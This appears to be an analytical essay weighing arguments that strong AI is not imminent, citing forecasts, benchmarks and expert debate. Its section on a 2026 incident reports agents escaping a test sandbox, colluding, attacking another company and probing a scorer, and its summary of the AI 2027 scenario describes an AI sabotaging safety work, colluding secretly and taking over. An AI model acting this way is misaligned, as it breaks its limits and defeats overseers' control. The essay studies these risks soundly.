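# Arguments that a dominant, destructive strong AI is not imminent and will not simply evolve

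## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need their intelligence, such as answering questions, proving theorems or writing other software. Researchers and philosophers have long disputed whether AI could one day escape human control and destroy humanity. Doubters tend to argue that a dominant, destructive strong AI is not imminent, because nobody knows how to build a machine that powerful and nobody will find out soon. They also argue that it will not simply evolve. In their view, people crave power because natural selection shaped their ancestors, whereas engineers design machines, so a machine would not appear on its own or want to rule anyone.

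That one sentence holds four claims:

- Strong AI is not near.
- Strong AI would not gain dominance over people.
- Strong AI would not be destructive.
- Strong AI would not arise unless somebody deliberately built it.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A company might build strong AI next year and keep it under control. A system might do enormous damage without dominating anyone, if a user got a weapon design from it and its operators then switched it off. Strong AI might also be fifty years away and still come about by accident. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support the others. Slow progress on a reasoning test, for example, is evidence about when strong AI might arrive, but not about whether it would obey.

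### Definitions, and how they move the date

Strong AI means AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase in 1980 for a different idea, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. A machine could be strong in the first sense and have no inner life. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

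"Imminent" has no agreed length. If it means "within ten years", a forecast can contradict the claim, but much then depends on how the machine is defined. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016, asks about two milestones that sound almost alike. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines being better at every task by 2042 and at every occupation by 2098.

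Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents instead put it 56 years later. The gap also appears in the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the dates differ because the labour question requires economic deployment as well as capability. Perhaps respondents read it that way, but the question was only when machines "could be built". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so wide.

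A sceptic can therefore cite 2098 and an opponent 2042, from the same questionnaire. Neither figure deserves much weight as a prediction. Only about 10% of the invited researchers answered, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, and the answers were nearly two years old by October 2026. A survey that used a looser definition gave earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, covers an October 2026 survey by the outlet Cybernews, which asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% thought that such a system already exists, and another 43.7% expected one within five years. The definition can explain only part of the difference, because the Cybernews sample was also small and different from the first survey's.

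Showing that strong AI is far off would not settle whether to worry about it now. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments by two of their critics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) treat "too far off" as a separate argument and reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than strong AI. Their reply has force against complacency, but it does not dispute the forecast that strong AI is far off. They also record an opposing view on early safety work from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares making specific safety proposals now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

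A dominant AI is a system, or a group of systems, that humans can no longer overrule or switch off. "Destructive" is harder to define. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer in 2024 was 10%, as Portfolio reports. If permanent disempowerment counts as destruction, then a dominant AI that keeps its position is destructive by definition, however kindly it treats people. To argue that an AI might rule without doing harm, one needs a narrower definition, such as causing mass death. The 10% figure doesn't help in choosing between these definitions, because the survey question combined extinction and disempowerment.

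### What natural selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment.
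3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

While all three hold, the population changes. He illustrates this with two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. Starting from one cell each, after *t* minutes the fast strain outnumbers the slow one by a factor of 2^(*t*/60), which doubles every hour. After ten hours the ratio is 1,024 to 1. An inherited difference in division time is enough to produce this ratio, without any cell attacking another or taking its food.

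Natural selection does not require living cells. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one variant doubled in 2.0 minutes, while the original strand took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled in 1.0 minute. A variant's reproductive advantage thus depends on its environment.

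Natural selection could act in the same way on a program that copies itself from computer to computer and contains a number that sets how many network addresses it tries per minute. Occasionally a copy has a different number. Copies that try 200 addresses reach more machines than copies that try 100, and they pass the 200 on, so eventually most copies are fast. This stops if any one condition is missing. If every copy is exact, as is normal for computer files, there is no variation. If each new copy resets the number to a factory value, there is no heredity. If an administrator installs exactly one copy on each machine, fast and slow versions leave equal numbers of copies. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later wording by Lewontin, from 1985, in which the three conditions are "necessary as well as sufficient".

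Lewontin did not specify why some variants reproduce more than others. The reason can be a drought, or a farmer who lets only the woolliest sheep breed. So "AI did not go through natural selection" may mean that nothing has selected among AI systems, which is false, or that people did the selecting, which is largely true.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, show how training differs from evolution. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. In further rounds, developers reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. Then they freeze the weights. Users usually get their answers from identical copies of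 the model, and conversations do not change those copies. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program that supplies a goal and a list of tools. The program carries out the commands in the model's output, such as searching for something or editing a file, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again until the task ends. The agent's notes are stored in files outside the weights. This kind of training adjusts a single network and needs no population of rivals, and a model ordinarily "reproduces" only when an operator starts another copy. Successive models have a sort of heredity, since developers reuse data, code and sometimes weights, but the developers decide what carries over.

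### Three routes, and three things that might evolve

Blind selection is selection in which no person decides what is copied. The self-copying program above undergoes it once it is loose on a network. For strong AI to arise this way, such programs would have to become more and more capable because capability helped them spread.

Breeding is selection by people. AI companies now combine roughly this process with deliberate design. Developers train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best scores, and users then download some models by the million and ignore others. But choosing among results gives people only partial control over them. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and a developer who keeps the model that users like best may get one that flatters them.

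Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. It requires a line of successors, but not a population or a struggle for survival. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence, decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next advance easier. The report adds that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to a model's design helped, which slows progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, although AI systems had not yet improved themselves recursively. The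 academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

One of these routes can turn into another. If an AI system runs the laboratory and picks which successor to copy, no person is deciding any longer. Breeding has then become blind selection under the definition above, even though the AI system chooses carefully.

"Arise by evolution" is also ambiguous because it could refer to three different things arising. The most obvious is intelligence, which came from blind selection in humans and comes from training in language models. The second is a drive to dominate, which is separate from intelligence, so even a very intelligent machine may lack evolved ambition. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The third is the ability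 to reproduce without permission, which is separate from the other two. A cold virus has this ability without any intelligence, while a very intelligent model may run only where its operators start it.

A program must be able to reproduce without permission before blind selection can act on it, because as long as people control every copy, the only selection is breeding. Somebody therefore has to build that ability or breed it by accident, or an AI system has to work out how to copy itself. After that, blind selection could improve the ability.

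The claim that strong AI will not evolve has no bearing on whether a company will finish building one in 2030. To conclude that nobody will build strong AI, one also needs the premise that only evolution can produce that kind of intelligence, and the claim gives no reason to believe this. Aircraft did not evolve, but they fly because engineers found another way to do it. The claim can support the narrower conclusion that strong AI will not arise without someone setting out to build it and, if dominance-seeking depends on evolved drives, that it will not seek power.

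### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) set out to find the exact steps at which the two camps' arguments diverge. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and premises, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared these in pairs, found 7,526 pairs in real conflict, and traced each conflict to its root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

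Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots and forecasts 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises. Current facts made up 19.0%, about half their share of the premises, and value judgments 11.1%. The study's example is the disagreement between the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey of scepticism mentioned above. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from that one. They also differ on whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one, and on whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

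Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism on which they rest. "No near-term path" and "no evolved drives" came out as separate mechanisms, filed under different questions, which fits the division into four claims. Some of the groups bear directly on it:

| Argument | Side | Reasoning chains | Speakers | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimists | 10 | 10 | Date |
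| AI lacks evolved drives and so has no motive to threaten people | Optimists | 6 | 5 | Drive to dominate |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity | Pessimists | 14 | 12 | Dominance and destruction |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | Pessimists | 10 | 10 | Route and dominance |
| Competitive selection leads to AI dominance | Pessimists | 2 | 1 | Route and drive |

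The study counts how often guests on one podcast made each argument and does not judge whether the arguments are sound. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, so the extraction looks reliable. The last row is surprising because only one guest argued that competition among AI systems would select for the ones that displace humanity. The other pessimists in the table expect people to build the dangerous machine, or expect AI to improve itself, so whether AI can evolve matters little to their arguments. The optimists' point about evolved drives still bears on these pessimists' claims about motive, but they answer that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources.

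## The verdicts of 2016 and 2026 that strong AI is not near

Sceptics can argue that strong AI is not near without predicting when it will arrive. They can point to something that people have and existing machines lack, and say that nobody need worry until someone supplies it. A Stanford panel argued this way in 2016, as did several academics and commentators in the summer of 2026, after the head of OpenAI announced that the world was already "in the singularity". Such an argument works only if today's systems really lack the thing in question and danger depends on it.

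### Stanford's panels of 2016 and 2021

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project, convenes a new panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel. Its seventeen members were mostly AI researchers and included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so in the near future. The panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

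The panel was describing the AI systems of 2016, each of which did one job. A program that beat the champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* could not drive a car, and every new application took years of research and had to be carefully built on its own. The panel considered several definitions of AI and found that no "general purpose" AI existed under any of them. Its brief was also limited to life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and it left out military uses.

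Critics at the time objected more to the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible than to the claim that AI is no imminent threat. An article on the site gotcha! quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the first claim controversial. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thought the outlook perhaps too optimistic but agreed that AI was no imminent threat.

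Michael Littman, who made the comparison with airbags, chaired the second panel. It too had seventeen members, and only the roboticist Julie Shah had also sat on the first. In AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the new panel judged that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". But it saw progress on three abilities that a general system would need:

- learning from raw material, such as text with words removed, without people labelling every example
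- learning many tasks one after another
- carrying a skill over from one task to a different one.

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, illustrates how far AI still had to go. Later versions learned without examples of human play and even without being given the rules. The method was general enough to learn different games, but each trained program could play only its own. The panel named common sense as an important thing AI still lacked, meaning a vast stock of background knowledge, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. It thought machines might never acquire common sense without closer contact with the physical world.

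The 2021 panel also annotated the earlier report. It commented on a phrase two sentences after the "imminent threat" verdict but did not mention the verdict itself in its published notes. In its 2021 chapter on dangers, AI100 wrote that losing "meaningful control" over AI systems becomes more concerning as they grow more capable and more deeply embedded in society. The tone differs from 2016, though the chapter is mostly about biased decisions, disinformation and the habit of treating AI as a cure for every social problem.

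The first verdict was correct about 2016, but its point about specialised systems no longer holds, because one language model can now translate, write software and tutor a student in chemistry. Such models appeared well within the panel's fifteen-year window. Some of the panel's other forecasts were bolder. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and its successors called one of its dates, 2020, overly optimistic. AI100's third report finds that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance", according to a one-line notice in *Inside the AI Index* (2026) from Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100. The other reason given in 2016, that machines have no lasting goals of their own, was repeated almost unchanged in the dispute of 2026.

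### The singularity dispute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview on July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The word usually means a point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes too fast to predict or control. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman means something milder, a gradual change that starts while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal. Almost any new capability can count as a sign that this kind of singularity has begun, so the claim is hard to refute and not very informative.

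The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives who use the word has defined it. (Elon is Elon Musk, who had made the same announcement.) Marcus tries the available definitions himself and finds that people have not merged with computers and that technology has not escaped human control, since "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". He also considers the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965, which surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. Marcus takes ten tasks that a system at the level of the best humans should manage, from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that current AI can do. He adds that employers who boasted of replacing staff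 with AI have been quietly hiring people again.

This is persuasive against Altman, but it is weaker as an argument that strong AI is far away, because Good's machine is a superintelligence, and a system could fall well short of that and still match ordinary professionals at most intellectual work. The count of two is Marcus's own, and a standard set by the best humans is a poor measure of how much harm a system could do. The rehiring is evidence about how useful AI is in offices. Marcus expects no superintelligence this decade, but he thinks one may come eventually and could be "out of our control" unless safety research improves radically.

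In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, object to the question itself, arguing that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could draw level with people. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes their description of AI as far beyond people at some tasks and "hopeless at others any child can do". They say that because the systems produce fluent language, people imagine a mind behind it that is catching up with their own.

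Sceptics are right that AI's abilities are uneven. But if there is no common scale, they can no more say that AI is still far below human level than others can say it has passed that level. Abilities then have to be compared one at a time, and some matter much more than others for the question of danger. A chess program can beat a person at chess even though it cannot tie a shoelace. Similarly, a system that excelled only at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning could be dangerous while failing at things any child can do.

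### Weights that do not change

Riemer and Peter also point out that a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make superintelligence an academic subject, agrees, though he is far less dismissive of Altman. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but no continual learning. He says using current AI is like working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also doubts that anyone would notice the moment of no return, just as an astronaut falling into a black hole feels no change when crossing the boundary from which nothing escapes.

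Continual learning means picking up new skills from experience without losing the old ones. This is hard for neural networks because the same weights store many skills at once. If a developer trains a network on task A and then only on task B, the changes that help with B overwrite some of what it learned for A. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. AI100 described one attempt to prevent it, in which a network learns to switch parts of itself on and off so that new training leaves some areas unchanged. In 2021 the panel counted this among the field's significant advances. Five years later, the models that most people use still don't learn continually.

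Engineers have partial substitutes for a model that learns as it works. An agent can save notes in files and use them the next day. Notes preserve facts and instructions well but preserve skill poorly, and they take up some of the limited text that a model can process at once. A company can also collect a model's experience and use it to train the next version, so the product improves over months even though no single model learns from its work.

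Whether a dangerous AI needs continual learning depends on how long the dangerous activity lasts. A cyberattack that is over in a weekend does not require it, provided the model already has the skills or can work out the rest as it goes. Holding power for years would, because opponents would study the system and change their methods, and a system that could not learn from this would fall behind. The lack of continual learning is therefore a better argument against lasting dominance than against severe damage, and it protects people only until someone develops it. Bostrom's other observation, about self-improvement, matters here because AI that speeds up AI research also speeds up the search for continual learning.

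### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a more fundamental objection. In a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he calls large language models (LLMs) "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He set out his reasoning in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He argues that people and animals learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that this knowledge, which he calls a world model, lets them imagine the results of different actions and choose one before trying any. A language model learns to predict text, and he doubts that text contains enough information about the world to make up for the difference.

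In talks, LeCun has added a short calculation. If each fragment of text a model produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments is right about 37% of the time and one of 10,000 fragments about once in 22,000 attempts, so long pieces of work would be practically impossible.

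The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If LeCun's formula described such agents, they would fail at nearly everything that takes a skilled person more than a short while. But by May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had put one model's time horizon at sixteen hours or more. The calculation therefore fails as a general proof, though LeCun's point about world models doesn't depend on it.

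Marcus made his own argument from architecture in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but badly on others, and he recommended combining them with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. AI100 reported the same weakness in 2021. This version of the objection is easier to test because it implies that a model should struggle in truly new situations.

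The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests for this. Its ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at release scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On September 3 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is 125 times the March score. The ratio exaggerates the improvement because the starting score was so low, but scores still rose from almost zero to well over half in less than six months.

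Astra has a second score from the same day, 99.9%, from a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% for comparisons because its Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. The same model with the same fixed weights did far better when the harness handled its working memory differently. For continual learning, this means that engineering outside the model can make up for much of what the weights don't retain, at least over the length of a game.

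OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that roughly matches strong AI. On the Standard harness, Astra still falls well short of people, who solve every task. Even a perfect score would not by itself meet the foundation's standard for AGI. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Passing one test shows only that AI can do the tasks in that test, and ARC-AGI-3 exists because models had become good at the earlier ones.

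The scores largely refute the claim that these systems cannot cope with anything new. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's position, since a small game on a screen is much simpler than a kitchen or a battlefield. Marcus can answer that a network inside a carefully built harness already resembles the hybrid he recommended. If so, the architecture he wanted is arriving, and his objection no longer gives a reason to expect a long delay. Of the abilities that the sceptics call missing, coping with the unfamiliar is also among the most relevant to dominance, because people who resist a machine will do things it was not trained to handle.

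Even if LeCun is right that language models will never lead to strong AI, that would rule out only one design. Companies can change designs, and LeCun himself left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on world models. His argument gives a reason to expect strong AI later than the language-model companies do, but how much later depends on how soon his alternative succeeds.

### Goals from outside, and the Hugging Face incident

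The last thing AI is said to lack is the same as in 2016. Riemer and Peter argue that AI systems have only the goals that people give them. Their opponents could cite a recent case. Days before Altman's interview, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths" to complete it.

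METR published its independent investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, whereas early press reports had described an attempt to steal the test answers.

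Critics of the singularity talk see the incident as a security failure. Riemer and Peter, quoted in The Week, blame OpenAI for "a gross failure of security governance". Marcus considers it a drill. He says that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that the company had not switched on its ordinary guardrail classifiers (programs that screen a model's output), and that a physical barrier would have stopped everything. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were working on a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

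Even if all of this is true, the episode can still be evidence of poorly controlled autonomy. People chose the task, but nobody at OpenAI chose to attack another company to complete it. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then worked together on something no one had asked for. Marcus partly concedes this when he writes that "we do have poorly controlled AI", though he adds that it is nothing new. His remark about the missing classifiers limits what the episode implies about ordinary products, which run with those safeguards on, but it is less reassuring about anyone who obtains a capable model and runs it without them.

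The off-switch argument also has a gap, because an off switch is useful only once somebody knows there is something to switch off. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face made it public on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them on July 20. That was a week after the attack ended, even though the agents had not set out to hide for the long term.

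The incident also makes fixed weights less reassuring. Each agent may have started with no experience of the job, but with 70,000 messages and files in circulation, what one agent found out could reach hundreds of others within the same operation without any change to the weights.

So a machine can do severe harm without goals of its own. A short task that somebody assigns can be enough, if the system is capable and nobody has properly limited the means it may use. To become dominant, the agents would also have had to continue after the task lost its point, secure their own computers and electricity, and keep running against the wishes of people who had noticed them. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported anything of that kind. What happened in July 2026 did not involve the "self-sustaining long-term goals" that the Stanford panel wrote about in 2016.

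## AI 2027 and the forecasts that disagree with it

Existing systems have not tried to hold power over people, but some forecasters expect systems that could do so within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how this might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025 as a month-by-month story with enough numbers for readers to check the early chapters against events.

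### The scenario, step by step

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which puts its best models to work on AI research.

- **2025:** AI agents can order a meal or write code, but they are unreliable. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world.
- **Early 2026:** A model named Agent-1 helps OpenBrain find better training methods 50% faster than its staff could alone.
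- **January 2027:** Agent-2 triples the pace. Its weights change every day as training continues, so it has the continual learning that today's models lack. Tests suggest that it could escape and copy itself if it tried. China steals it in February.
- **March 2027:** Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. The search for better methods goes only four times faster, because research also needs experiments and good judgment.
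- **September 2027:** Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research, and 300,000 copies make a year's progress in methods every week.

By then Agent-4 has the wrong goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its trainers could check honesty only in narrow areas, so it pursues success and treats the company's rules as obstacles. Researchers catch it sabotaging safety work, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In the other, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the resulting system kills nearly everyone with biological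 weapons.

In *AI 2027*, people build every system up to Agent-4, and Agent-4 builds the next one, so the route is recursive self-improvement. Blind selection plays almost no part. The drive for power comes from instrumental convergence. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that a single copy of Agent-4 does not mind being shut down, but that the copies as a group protect themselves and gather resources because this helps with everything else they pursue. A sceptic answering *AI 2027* would therefore have to dispute either its dates or its claim that training produces such goals.

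The dates were less certain than the title suggests. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, 2027 was only the year they thought most likely, and their medians were later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified in a November 2025 note. For example, a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still not reach a cumulative 50% until 2030. Lifland also acknowledged that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Details such as the theft in February or the 6–4 vote could turn out wrong without much affecting the main forecast.

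### How events have compared

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared measurable quantities with the scenario and estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of its pace. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start at the end of 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the takeoff would start in mid-2028 and reach superintelligence in mid-2030.

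The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want one subject to count for so much, so they averaged whole categories instead, which gave 58–66%.

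Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. The later grading leaves out the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had been too optimistic, and the computing figures for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It is hard to know how much of the rise comes from the change in which predictions were graded.

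The scenario predicted that China would start merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign of this. The leading American companies are also closer together than the scenario predicted. A larger problem is that the grading covers the predictions that were easy to make. More revenue, bigger data centres and better coding agents all extended existing trends, and someone who thought the 2027 chapters absurd could have predicted them too. A good score for 2025 and 2026 makes an early automated programmer more believable, but it is little evidence that an AI will deceive a government.

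### How METR measures a time horizon

The case for early dates relies heavily on METR's time horizons. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

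*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. With *β* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only 4.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

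| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The choice of tasks matters even more. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's earlier task set and 214 minutes on the newer one.

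METR first estimated the growth rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With the newer tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days if the series starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. As a rough check, the horizon in the table grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in 36 months, which is 8.1 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The true doubling time could be shorter, since 16 hours is a minimum.

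METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That is about the level where measurements would be most useful. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of the tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate by many hours. No later measurement has solved this. In mid-August, Mythos Preview was still the newest model in METR's list of updates, and METR described the figures it had published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

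### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would reach a month after 3.4 doublings if the trend continued. Counting from March 2026, that would take about 14 months at four months per doubling (May 2027) or about 24 months at seven months per doubling (March 2028).

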